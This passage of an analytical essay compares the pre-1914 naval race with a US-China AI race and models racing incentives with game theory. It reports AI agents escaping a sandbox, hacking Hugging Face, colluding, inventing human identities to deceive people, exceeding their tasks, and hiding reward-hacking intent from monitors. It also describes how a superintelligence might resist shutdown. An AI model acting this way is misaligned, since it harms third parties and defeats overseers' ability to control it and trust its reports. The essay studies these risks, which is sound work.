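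The strawberry picker is misaligned, like the systems that worry the critics, but it can do so little that it causes only a local accident. The amount of cordite aboard Vanguard limited the damage it could do, and the navy knew that amount to the pound. A misaligned AI system has no such fixed limit, because the harm it can do grows with its abilities.

Losing control of a very capable AI system is the clearest shared hazard. Rendall and colleagues reason that a superintelligence with almost any goal would try to avoid being shut down, because it could not achieve the goal afterwards. It might spread copies of itself through the internet, break into critical systems to gain bargaining power, or persuade people to leave it running. None of these methods depends on which country the system started in. The system could also do harm without hating anyone. Rendall and colleagues quote Stephen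 Hawking's comparison with an engineer who has nothing against ants but floods an anthill to build a hydroelectric dam. Classifying this danger as shared does not show how likely it is, which would take separate evidence.

A supporter of racing could accept all of this and still care who builds the system, because the same disaster is less likely if the more careful country gets there first. Leopold Aschenbrenner made a version of this argument in 2024, when he said that a comfortable American lead would leave time for extra work on alignment. This is a fair point about probability, but the danger is still shared, because if the careful country failed anyway, its citizens would be no safer than its rival's.

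### What the rivals could see

Britain could learn much about the German fleet by reading German law. In July 1910 a minister told Parliament that Germany's Fleet Laws required 38 battleships, 20 armoured cruisers, 38 small cruisers and 144 destroyers for 1920 (Hansard, 1910). The Admiralty could also watch factories. McKenna said that in the winter of 1907–8 it knew the arms firm Krupp and the German shipyards were expanding, but had no sign that Germany meant to build ahead of schedule (Hansard, 1909).

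The speed of construction was much harder to observe, and this was enough to cause the scare of 1909. When someone in Parliament asked whether the government's own sources confirmed the German completion dates, the answer was that Britain had to accept the official ones. After Watson reached Berlin in 1910, he suggested to German officers that the two navies might agree to exchange information (Seligmann 2024, *Pulling Away from the Precipice*). Churchill wanted to go further and arrange mutual inspections, which he hoped would reduce spying. He put the idea on his agenda for a visit to Kiel in 1914, but the foreign secretary, Edward Grey, objected to the trip and Churchill never went.

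AI is harder to observe, as Cai's contrast with warheads suggests. Rendall and colleagues regard current measures of AI capabilities as imprecise and often wrong. A data centre is at least as easy to find as a shipyard, but it looks much the same from outside whether its computers are training a superintelligence or recommending films. Rendall and colleagues also expect that better algorithms will eventually allow superintelligence to be built on widely available hardware, and counting data centres would then be even less useful. A few months' uncertainty about ships led Britain to double its building programme for the year, so governments could easily overreact to a rumour about a rival's AI.

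The Admiralty did not always know what Germany was building, but it knew that its own ships would not choose their own targets. The developer of an advanced AI model may be less sure of its own product, since such models can often detect tests and sometimes behave differently during them. A government could therefore overestimate its rival's progress while underestimating the danger from its own laboratories.

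### Who owned them

Private firms such as Vickers, which launched Vanguard, built many of the dreadnoughts, but they built them for governments. McKenna told Parliament to think of battleships as "machines of which the output is fighting capacity", and only navies had much use for that. Governments could also control the ships completely. When the Admiralty decided in August 1914 to keep Turkey's two dreadnoughts, the Turkish crews who had already come to Britain to collect them went home without the ships.

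Companies own most of the leading AI systems and sell the public access to them. A model that could help an army plan an attack may be used mostly to write code or answer letters, so a government that restricted it would also restrict ordinary business. AI also has many developers. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. The survey is old, and most of those programmes were probably never close to success, but even one careless developer with enough computing power might be dangerous.

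Because private companies are developing advanced AI, an agreement between two governments would achieve less than it would have in 1912. A treaty from Haldane's mission could have covered every capital ship that Britain and Germany were building. A treaty on superintelligence between China and the United States would have to bind their companies too, and it would not cover a developer in a third country. A company could also cause a disaster for every state without any government having decided to take the risk.

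### Whether a rival's failure is good news

In the naval race, each side gained from the other's failures. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, the German fleet sank more ships than it lost. 1914-1918-online's *High Seas Fleet* says the German public saw this as an overwhelming victory. The loss of Vanguard also helped Germany, though not by much, because in Schleihauf's view the ship was obsolescent by 1917. If the Admiralty had discovered before the war that German cordite was unstable, it would have had no military reason to tell Berlin, because faulty German ships would have made Britain safer.

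Loss of control reverses this. Rendall and colleagues argue that no state has an interest in its rivals losing control of superintelligence, so a state that learned how to align such a system would have good reason to tell everyone else. They cite the electronic locks that Allison mentioned, which the United States shared information about with the Soviet Union. If a Chinese laboratory were about to lose control of a superintelligence, the United States would want the laboratory to keep control, even if the two countries were enemies in every other respect.

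Most failures would still benefit a rival. If a Chinese company's model misread X-rays, American companies would win some of its customers. A government that wanted to build superintelligence first would also be pleased if its rival's project simply did not work. But outsiders may not be able to tell these failures from dangerous ones. If a model ignored instructions, they might see only an embarrassment for its maker when the maker was starting to lose control of it, and by the time the difference was clear, it could be too late to help.

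Sharing safety methods can also strengthen a rival. Better rules for storing cordite would have saved German sailors but also kept German ships in the battle line. Similarly, a method that makes AI obey its owner makes it more useful to that owner, including as a weapon. The United States would therefore have reason to give China such a method only if it feared a Chinese superintelligence that obeyed nobody more than one that obeyed Beijing.

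## How good is the evidence that advanced AI endangers every state?

There is good evidence that advanced AI systems sometimes break rules and deceive people, but much weaker evidence that such a system could endanger every state. No system has come close to doing that, so the argument depends on a forecast about AI more capable than today's. The forecast is plausible enough that governments should take it seriously, but nobody can reliably estimate how likely it is.

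### Break-ins by AI agents in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, admitted that two of its models had hacked Hugging Face, a website where programmers store and share AI models and code (The Irish Times, *OpenAI says two of its models went rogue*, 2026). The models had broken out of a closed test environment and reached the internet. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says rogue AI agent attack hit other companies* (2026) reports that they also got into accounts on four other services, which OpenAI did not name. According to Hugging Face's timeline, as reported in The News International's *New details show how far the OpenAI hack went* (2026), the attack lasted four and a half days and involved about 17,600 actions, all without human involvement.

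In August two staff members of METR, an American organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, and a contractor from the safety group Redwood Research investigated the attack. They published their account as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The attackers were AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) reports that there were roughly 700 of them. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but they found a way to communicate and pursued goals that none of them could have achieved alone.

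This incident was misalignment outside the laboratory and a small, temporary loss of control. Hugging Face had no part in OpenAI's test, so a failure at one company harmed others that had not agreed to the risk. But the known victims were a handful of companies, and no government was in danger.

Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, reports in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that its Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission in four cases. All four happened in cybersecurity tests built by the same outside partner. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected Claude to the real internet. These cases are weaker evidence of misalignment than the Hugging Face attack, because a model that mistakes a real target for a simulated one may not be defying anyone.

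Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts for such cases and found three. It had overlooked a batch, and discovered the fourth case in August while gathering transcripts for METR, seven months after the break-in. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found nothing else as serious. Most of those transcripts probably gave the model no opportunity to do this kind of harm, so four cases in 481 million is not a failure rate.

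In *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, the technology writer Glyn Moody (2026) counts three major escapes but objects to calling any of these agents rogue. In one, during tests at Britain's AI Security Institute, agents invented human identities to deceive people. In another, OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki to work on tasks together, and sometimes posed as its administrator. Moody is right that "rogue" suggests a rebellion, when the agents on the wiki were trying to solve their tasks. But AI can be a shared hazard without rebelling, just as the dam builder in Hawking's example can flood an anthill without hating ants.

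### What safety tests can detect

OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of its results in safety tests. The company had planned to add the model to ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex in October 2026 (CNA, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026). Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, reports that it did worse than the previous model in two evaluations, one of whether a model stays within its authorised limits and one of whether it reports its own actions accurately. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model was highly deceptive and would go beyond its task without checking back (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026).

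The episode is partly reassuring, because the tests found the problem and the company gave up a product launch. It also shows that a newer model can behave worse than an older one even when its developer is trying to prevent that. Cancelling a release keeps a model from the public but doesn't prevent harm during testing, which is when the Hugging Face attack happened.

Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported a more worrying result in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to look for misbehaviour. The researchers trained a model on coding tasks, where it sometimes cheated by making the tests pass without solving the problem. When they penalised it for written reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat, it learned to hide the intention and went on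 cheating.

The experiment shows how a developer could make its model look safer without making it safer, though cheating on coding tasks is a long way from a catastrophe. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, has a similar worry about the industry's tests in general. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) calls the science of loss of control "nascent" and says there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but training may have only taught their models to do well on those tests, so a bad score is stronger evidence of a problem than a good score is of safety.

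### How companies rate the danger, and who checks them

Anthropic publishes estimates of the risk that misaligned models will contribute to a catastrophe. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) put the risk from the models of summer 2025 at "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic raised the rating from "very low" to "low" in its August 2026 report, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on that report's security findings.

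In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic thinks its models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, and very unlikely to have a severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects all their behaviour. If they do have such a misalignment, the company considers it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe. It admits that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow, and that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

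METR's October 2026 review of this argument is probably the most useful single piece of evidence on the question. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less credit to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They also relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report, described their own review as relatively lightweight, and gave Anthropic the right to veto it, though Anthropic removed nothing.

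If today's models are thought safe mainly because their capabilities are weak, that reassurance will not last, because every leading developer is trying to build more capable ones. The second International AI Safety Report, published in February 2026 and chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, similarly judged that existing systems lacked the capabilities to cause loss of control but were improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously. It also reported that experts disagreed about how likely loss of control was. The summer's disclosures, which came after the report, strengthened its point about autonomy.

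Capabilities could also grow faster once models do much of the research that improves them. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Six months earlier, METR (2026) had accepted a rating of "very low" for an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small survey about how people used the model, and had counted one missing answer as a no. METR accepted the rating because other evidence, including its own tests, suggested that the model could not do the research.

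Outsiders can see only part of the evidence. METR had extensive access to private data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That is a reasonable commercial motive, but it leaves foreign governments unable to check the evidence themselves. Beijing, for example, would have to trust an American company's summary or METR's conclusions about data that Beijing cannot see to judge whether American AI endangers China.

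Independent evidence about Chinese developers is harder to find. METR assessed AI agents inside leading companies in a pilot for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), but the participants (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) were all American. Models from different countries may well have similar faults, since developers train them in broadly similar ways, but that is an inference.

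### From a local failure to a danger for every state

A failure like the Hugging Face attack would endanger every state only if the system could overcome governments' defences, its effects spread across borders, and people failed to stop it in time.

The evidence is weakest on how capable AI will become. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, argues that AI will not stop at the human level. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) give the example of the board game Go, where AI went within about a year from never beating even the weakest human professionals to never losing to the best. This shows that the human level need not be a barrier. But a Go program can play millions of games against itself and learn immediately who won each one, and nobody can practise defeating a government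 that way. Rendall and colleagues mention another doubt, that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production.

MIRI's argument also depends on superintelligent AI having the wrong goals. Bensinger and colleagues think this is very likely, and conclude that building such AI with anything like present methods would probably lead to human extinction. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an Anthropic researcher who posts as evhub (2025) considers existing models "pretty well aligned" but is still very worried about future ones. These views are consistent, because methods that work on a system people can supervise might fail on one that is cleverer than its supervisors. For the same reason, the good behaviour of current models is weak evidence either way about the systems that could endanger a state.

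It is easier to believe that a dangerous AI system could spread across borders. Software crosses them all the time, and the attack on Hugging Face moved from one company's computers to another's over the ordinary internet. A large model needs a lot of specialised hardware, so a stolen or escaped copy could not run on just any laptop, but it might find suitable hardware elsewhere. Rendall and colleagues quote a suggestion by the researcher Lukas Gloor that a superintelligence could send its code to foreign governments and promise to help them dominate the world. This is speculation, but it describes one way rivalry between states could spread the danger. A system could also cause harm abroad without spreading itself if it released something that spread, such as a virus.

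The incidents so far give mixed evidence on the third condition. None of the systems involved took lasting control of anything, and people could investigate the incidents afterwards. But Anthropic didn't detect its January break-in until August, and Moody says OpenAI knew about the wiki for months before the public did. Those delays did little damage because the agents were not trying to entrench themselves. A more capable system trying to avoid shutdown could do much more damage in seven months.

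The three conditions are not independent, because a system capable enough to overcome a government's defences would also be better at spreading and at resisting shutdown. Suppose a sceptic gives each condition a 10% chance. If they were independent, the chance of all three would be one in 1,000. But if the chance of such capability is 10%, and each of the other two conditions then has a 50% chance, the chance of all three is 2.5%, or 25 times as high. These figures are invented, but they show that the estimate depends heavily on how one condition affects the others, which no incident so far has tested.

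A runaway AI system also might not harm every state. One that only disrupted computer networks would hurt South Korea far more than a country where most people still use cash and paper records. It might also do most of its damage in the country where it started. Where people lived would stop mattering much only if a system took resources that people everywhere need or killed on a huge scale. The most severe danger is therefore the one that all states most clearly share, but it also has the least direct evidence.

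### Fearon's doubts about superintelligence

In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), James Fearon argues that even AGI would not free a state from the threat of nuclear retaliation. An attacker would have to destroy nearly all of its enemy's weapons at once, without being able to rehearse the attack under real conditions. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random or keep important systems off computer networks. Fearon therefore thinks people may be overstating the worst effects of AGI.

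Fearon's argument is strong against the idea that AI will soon give one country a decisive military advantage. It is less relevant to loss of control, because a misaligned system might have no country to protect from retaliation. But part of it still applies, because a system that tried to overpower humanity could not rehearse the attempt either, and it would face many defenders who could improvise. Scenarios in which a superintelligence wins on its first try tend to depend on the assumption that enough intelligence can replace practice, and Fearon gives good reasons to doubt that it always can.

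He also objects on more philosophical grounds that superintelligence is by definition beyond what people can now conceive of, and asks how anyone can define it well enough to reason about it. Rendall and colleagues think he uses this to discount the threat, and reply that a danger can be hard to imagine without being improbable. Hardly anybody could have conceived of a virus before modern medicine, yet biological warfare is now a real risk.

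Rendall and colleagues' reply removes a bad reason for calling the danger improbable, but they also need a reason to call it probable, and the reply gives none. Many other things that people once could not conceive of turned out to be harmless. If nobody can picture a superintelligence, confident predictions that it would kill everyone are as doubtful as confident predictions that it would not. Rendall and colleagues seem to accept some of this, since they quote the researcher Rose Hadshar's 2023 conclusion that it was hard to be extremely confident in either direction.

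They therefore fall back on precaution, and say it would be foolish to ignore a danger this large even if it is probably unfounded. This is a good argument against doing nothing, but it does not show how much a government should give up. A state could reasonably fund safety research because of a 1% chance of disaster and still refuse to let a rival overtake it, so the criticism of the Thucydides Trap depends heavily on the size of the risk.

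### What researchers believe

The best-known survey of AI researchers is of limited use for estimating that risk. It questioned 2,778 researchers in 2023, and according to Rendall and colleagues, 40% of them saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI, whether superintelligent or not, would emerge by 2043. But power-seeking is only one of the conditions for a catastrophe, and the answers are now three years old, a long time in this field.

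Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), and 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. One camp saw AI as a controllable tool, and the other saw it as an agent that people might not be able to control. Only 21% of the experts had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same means, such as staying switched on. The least worried experts were the least familiar with such ideas.

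A survey of this kind cannot establish whether reading more about AI risk would make the sceptics more worried, because people who are already worried are also more likely to read about it. It does show that an expert in building AI may never have studied the argument that humans could lose control of it, so a vote among such experts is weaker evidence than it appears.

Individual estimates are no steadier. Bensinger and colleagues quote the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, who helped develop modern AI, as saying he would tell governments that AI had a 10% chance of wiping out humanity within 20 years. They also quote him as saying, in April 2024, that he actually thought the existential risk was above 50%. Hinton has good reasons to be worried, and the numbers reflect how worried he is, but no one could calculate them from data.

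What companies are willing to give up may be better evidence. Cotra reports that after the recent incidents both OpenAI and Anthropic said they had slowed some of their training to improve safety. An AI company that slows its training loses money and perhaps its lead, so the leaders of these companies probably do believe there is a problem. The delays are harder to explain as advertising for a powerful product than the companies' warnings are.

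### Cyber tools in the hands of criminals

A nearer danger is that powerful AI will help criminals and other small groups carry out cyberattacks. This requires neither superintelligence nor loss of control, since the system may do exactly what its user wants. In May 2026, shortly before Trump and Xi met in Beijing, former Microsoft executive Craig Mundie and columnist Thomas Friedman called this danger a common foe of China and the United States. In their column, reprinted in the Oman Observer as *US, China have a common foe. It’s not the USSR* (2026), they compare the moment to Nixon's 1972 visit to Mao, when fear of the Soviet Union brought the two countries together. They warn that "two guys in a cave with a laptop" and the latest models could attack any society's critical infrastructure.

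The evidence for this danger is much better. If OpenAI's agents could break into a real company without human help, someone could presumably use a similar model to do the same on purpose. Even Fearon, who doubts the larger claims about superintelligence, thinks the main threat from AGI is that it could give individuals and small groups access to weapons of mass destruction. Miles Brundage, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, expects AI to make cyberattacks and biological weapons much easier for people without special skills.

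Safeguards reduce the danger but can fail unnoticed. When Anthropic's models got into outside systems, they were being tested without their usual cyber safeguards, as is normal, so the public versions should be harder to misuse. But according to the commentary on the August risk report, the company failed to notice an eleven-month gap in one of its filters against chemical and biological misuse.

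The incidents still don't fully support the column's claims. The agents got into a website for programmers and some online accounts, but power stations and water supplies may have much better defences. Defenders can also use the same models to find and repair weaknesses before criminals discover them, although small organisations may be slow to do so.

The comparison with the Soviet Union also overstates the shared threat. The Soviet Union was a single adversary that both China and the United States feared, whereas criminals choose their victims, and a government may tolerate a gang that robs only foreigners. Each government also wants powerful cyber tools for its own spies, so it has less reason to welcome limits on them than to welcome a way of controlling superintelligence. China and the United States could both benefit from catching the same thieves and still keep hacking each other.

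## How does a shared danger change the incentive to race?

A shared danger can change the incentive so that racing is no longer a government's best choice whatever its rival does, but only if the rival is likely to race too. A selfish government that takes the danger seriously may still try to build superintelligence first if it expects its rival to build it anyway and thinks defeat would be nearly as bad as extinction.

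### Racing for relative power

An arms race over relative power is usually a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and end up worse off than if they had cooperated. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses payoffs like these to represent the view of people who want their country to race. Higher numbers are better, and A's payoff comes first.

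| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets a payoff of 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. A should therefore race in either case, and so should B, which leaves each with 2 when both could have had 3 by holding back. The Anglo-German naval race before 1914 was roughly like this, since either country would have lost ground by cutting back alone.

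*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) expresses the same idea as a formula. A state's security equals its own AI capability minus its rival's capability multiplied by the strength of the rivalry. Work on safety slows the growth of capability, so a state that pauses alone always becomes less secure. The formula has no term for a catastrophe, which makes a prisoner's dilemma almost inevitable. The paper ranks capability above safety because it treats defeat by a rival as an immediate danger and misalignment as a prospective one. Governments may well think that way, but a more distant danger can still make racing a bad idea.

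### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, or stag hunt, in which each side prefers to cooperate if the other does and to defect if the other defects. The title refers to calls for an American crash programme like the one that built the atomic bomb. A commission that advises Congress on China had recommended such a programme for AGI in November 2024.

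Katzke and Futerman accept the assumptions of those who want America to race to build superintelligence, and argue that these assumptions imply that racing is extremely dangerous. The main assumption is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear-armed rivals. They also assume that states are reasonably rational, understand what superintelligence could do, and care most about their own survival. They take no position on how likely people are to lose control of superintelligence.

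Losing control of an AI system is more dangerous if the system is powerful enough to give its owner a decisive military advantage. A system that could overwhelm the armed forces of any great power could also overwhelm those of the country that built it. *The Selfish Moratorium*, from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, contrasts this with the Manhattan Project, which was building a bomb that would devastate its target and endanger its owner only through the enemy's response. This part of the argument is hard to dispute, because a system too weak to endanger its own country would probably also be too weak to provide the military advantage that motivates the race.

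Katzke and Futerman also argue that a decisive advantage makes loss of control more likely. If AI improved gradually, other states would have time to catch up, steal the technology or interfere with the project. A decisive advantage would therefore probably require a sudden jump in capability, perhaps because AI had begun to automate AI research. Such a jump would leave little time to develop ways to control the new system. Racing also draws people and money away from research on control.

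This second step is less secure because a state might gain a decisive advantage from several specialised systems, such as one that tracked submarines and another that shot down missiles, without building anything that could act on its own across many fields. Katzke and Futerman chose superintelligence because it is the clearest case, and they think much of its military value comes from its ability to act autonomously. Their argument is therefore strong against a race to superintelligence but much weaker against competition in military AI generally. They seem to accept this limit, since they say America could pursue a general technological lead without racing to superintelligence.

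The argument against racing also includes two risks that do not depend on losing control of AI. The first is war. If China thought America was about to gain a decisive advantage, it might attack American data centres or chip factories, perhaps with cyber or conventional weapons to try to keep the war limited. America could avoid this risk if China did not understand what superintelligence meant, but then China would not be racing and America would have no reason to race either. Secrecy would also be difficult, since even the Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union. China might decide not to attack because it expected to win the race, but that would require a race so close that neither side could spare time for safety.

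Winning the race could also endanger democracy. Whoever controlled a system that could defeat every foreign army could probably overpower their own government too, so an American victory might destroy the liberal democracy it was supposed to protect. A state could therefore regret entering the race even if it won and kept control of its system.

### How much trust restraint requires

Katzke and Futerman give each state a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Their printed table matches these payoffs only if the column player's payoff comes first in each cell. In the usual order, with the row player's payoff first, holding back would be the best choice whatever the rival did, so there would be no dilemma.

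These payoffs show how much trust a state needs. Let p be the probability that the rival holds back. The expected payoffs are:

- **Holding back:** 10p + 0(1 − p) = 10p
- **Racing:** 2p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + p

Holding back is better when 10p is greater than 1 + p, so p, the chance that the rival holds back, must be above 1/9, or about 11%. On these figures, a state should hold back even if it thinks there is an 85% chance that its rival is racing. Katzke and Futerman do not calculate this threshold, but they argue generally that states need less trust as mutual restraint becomes more attractive relative to mutual racing. They conclude that inspections could be far from perfect and still support an agreement.

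The 1/9 threshold depends on illustrative numbers, one of which seems to understate the harm of holding back alone. A state that does so gets 0, only one point less than if both had raced, yet the argument for racing assumes that falling into a rival's power is among the worst things that can happen to a state. If holding back alone is worth −10 and the other payoffs stay the same, a state should hold back only when p is greater than 11/19, or about 58%. Both sides would still prefer mutual restraint, but they would need much better inspections.

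Even so, *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) notes that a trust dilemma is easier to solve than a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side wants to cheat even if it is sure the other will not, so an agreement needs some punishment for cheating. In a trust dilemma, neither side has a reason to cheat unless it suspects the other will, so good information may be enough to keep both from cheating.

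### When building still pays

Katzke and Futerman also describe a case in which a selfish state should build superintelligence despite the danger to everyone. America is about to develop it and estimates a 10% chance of losing control, which would threaten human survival. If America abstains, it estimates a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence instead. China would then either lose control or gain a decisive advantage, and a state that cares only about its own survival considers these outcomes equally bad. America therefore builds superintelligence, because doing so halves its risk of disaster.

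A simple model shows what the answer depends on. It is an illustration and does not come from Katzke and Futerman. Let r be the risk that superintelligence causes a catastrophe, whoever builds it, and let the catastrophe have a cost of 1. Let d be the cost of defeat, which happens if the rival builds superintelligence and keeps control of it. Let q be the chance that the rival builds it if one's own state abstains. Suppose that building ensures coming first, and ignore the expense of building and any benefit of victory beyond avoiding defeat. The expected costs are:

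- **Building:** r
- **Abstaining:** q × [r + (1 − r)d]

Building is worthwhile only when q is greater than r / (r + (1 − r)d). The table gives this threshold for several values of r and d.

| Risk of catastrophe (r) | Defeat as bad as catastrophe (d = 1) | Defeat half as bad (d = 0.5) | Defeat a tenth as bad (d = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 1% | 2% | 9% |
| 10% | 10% | 18% | 53% |
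| 30% | 30% | 46% | 81% |

The top row describes dreadnoughts, which carried almost no risk of a catastrophe for everyone, so any chance that the rival would build them was a reason to build first. Katzke and Futerman's example has a 10% risk of catastrophe and treats defeat as equally bad, so a government should build if it sees more than a 10% chance that its rival will. America builds because it sees a 20% chance that China will. If the risk were 30% and defeat only half as bad as catastrophe, that threshold would be about 46%, and a government that saw a 40% chance of its rival building should abstain.

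The threshold quantifies the incentive that the Thucydides Trap leaves out, but it depends on how bad defeat would be as much as on the shared danger. At a 10% risk of catastrophe, the threshold is 10% if defeat is as bad as catastrophe and 53% if defeat is a tenth as bad.

A state's own actions may also affect the chance that its rival builds superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing makes rivals more likely to race, so a government that starts a crash programme because it fears China may give China a reason to start one. Diplomacy could lower the chance. In Katzke and Futerman's example, an agreement that reduced the chance of a Chinese project from 20% to 5% would make abstaining the safer choice for America, even though superintelligence would be just as dangerous and defeat just as bad.

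### If the rival is certain to build

If the rival is certain to build advanced AI, and the danger is the same whoever builds it, that danger gives a state no reason to abstain. The state faces the same risk of catastrophe either way, but if it abstains, it may also be conquered. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, concede that it may be warranted in this case, though they think such certainty is implausible.

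Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, derives a more elaborate version of this result and calls it the "cancellation effect". In the model, two players are close to deploying AGI. Whoever deploys first pays an investment cost and, if the system is safe, takes the prize. If the system isn't safe, both players suffer the same catastrophe, so its size doesn't affect a player's choice between leading and following.

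Suppose the investment costs 1, the follower gets no share of the prize, and the system has a 90% chance of being safe. By Tan's formulas, each player would rather lead than follow once the prize is worth more than about 1.1, whether a catastrophe would do 100 or 1,000 in damage. But deployment is worth its risks only if the prize is worth more than about 12 when the damage is 100, or 112 when it is 1,000. Tan calls the range between these thresholds a "suicide region", where players deploy despite expecting a net loss, and a worse catastrophe widens it. In Tan's model of nuclear weapons, by contrast, a state can avoid the disaster by not striking first, so a more destructive war is a stronger deterrent.

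Tan's result is alarming, but it assumes that the race is already under way and that each player's rival will deploy if the player does not. If both players could hold back, each would have a payoff of zero, which is better than an expected loss. The model therefore does not refute Katzke and Futerman, who ask how two states might avoid reaching the point where a rival is certain to build. It does suggest that a more frightening account of the catastrophe would do little good if each government still believed the other was going ahead.

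The cancellation also depends on the risk being equal. Suppose that haste raises a state's own risk of catastrophe to 30%, while a rival building without competition has a 10% risk. Suppose too that catastrophe counts as a loss of 1 and defeat as a loss of 0.1. Building then has an expected loss of 0.30. Abstaining has an expected loss of 0.10 from the rival's possible catastrophe and 0.09 from defeat, or 0.19 in all. The state should let its rival win, even though the rival is certain to build. This holds only while defeat is less than about 22% as bad as catastrophe, so a government that considers defeat worse than that would still build.

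Many governments would assume that they are more careful than their rivals. This gives them an extra incentive to race, which Tan calls a "saviour premium". It equals the loss from a catastrophe multiplied by the difference between the two systems' estimated chances of being safe. If the loss would be 100, and a government thinks its own system is 90% likely to be safe and its rival's 80%, the premium is 10. The premium grows with the size of the loss, so the government most worried about extinction could be the keenest to race. Two rivals might also each think they are the safer one, in which case at least one would be wrong.

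### Grace's argument that AI is not an arms race

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, has argued for several years that AI is not clearly an arms race. She wrote in TIME in 2023 that a country in a classic arms race could at least get ahead and win, whereas in AI "the winner may be advanced AI itself". She compared AI development to a crowd standing on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could reach the riches by stepping carefully, but one person considers sprinting because Bob might sprint, and Bob would be clumsier. This motive is much like Tan's saviour premium.

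Grace had already shown with three small games how the danger changes the incentives. In the ordinary arms race described by Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, weapons cost one unit, and a country that arms alone takes ten units from the other. Each country should arm whatever the other does. In her "suicide race", any building destroys everything, and nobody should build even if the other side does. Between these is a game in which building has a 50% chance of destroying everything, at a cost of ten units to each country. The expected payoffs are then:

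| | Rival does not build | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Do not build | 0 | −10 |
| Build | −1 | −6 |

Each country should now do what its rival does, which makes this a trust dilemma. With Grace's numbers, the game is a prisoner's dilemma if the chance of destruction is below 45%, and nobody should build if it is above 90%. A 10% risk would therefore leave the two countries in an ordinary arms race. But in these numbers, extinction is no worse than losing ten units to a rival. If extinction were ten times worse, the trust dilemma would begin at a risk of only about 8%. Grace says the parameters are made up, and claims only that nobody should take an arms race for granted.

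She also describes a case in which a country should go slowly even though its rival is racing. In her spreadsheet model, unaligned AGI has a 7% chance of causing doom and another 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future. A country that puts all its effort into safety has no chance of finishing first, but half the benefit of its safety work passes to the rival, which outweighs the lost chance of winning. But she assumes here that the rival is fairly benign, with only a 5% chance of spoiling a good outcome. A government that expected tyranny if it lost would reject both that assumption and the conclusion.

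In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) distinguishes what people are doing from what it is in their interest to do. Champions who play chess furiously at an event where all the prizes are for checkers are making a mistake. She also imagines cities that each drag a wooden horse through their gates for fear that an enemy will get one first, though nobody knows whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers. Her distinction is a good reply to the argument that AI must be an arms race because companies and governments say they are racing.

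However, a mistaken rival may be as dangerous as a shrewd one. If a city is determined to bring in a Trojan horse that might release an army on the whole region, its neighbours are at risk whether or not the city has judged its own interests correctly. Similarly, a government's decision about whether to build superintelligence depends on how likely its rival is to build it, and a rival that misunderstands the danger may be more likely to do so.

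### How large the danger has to be

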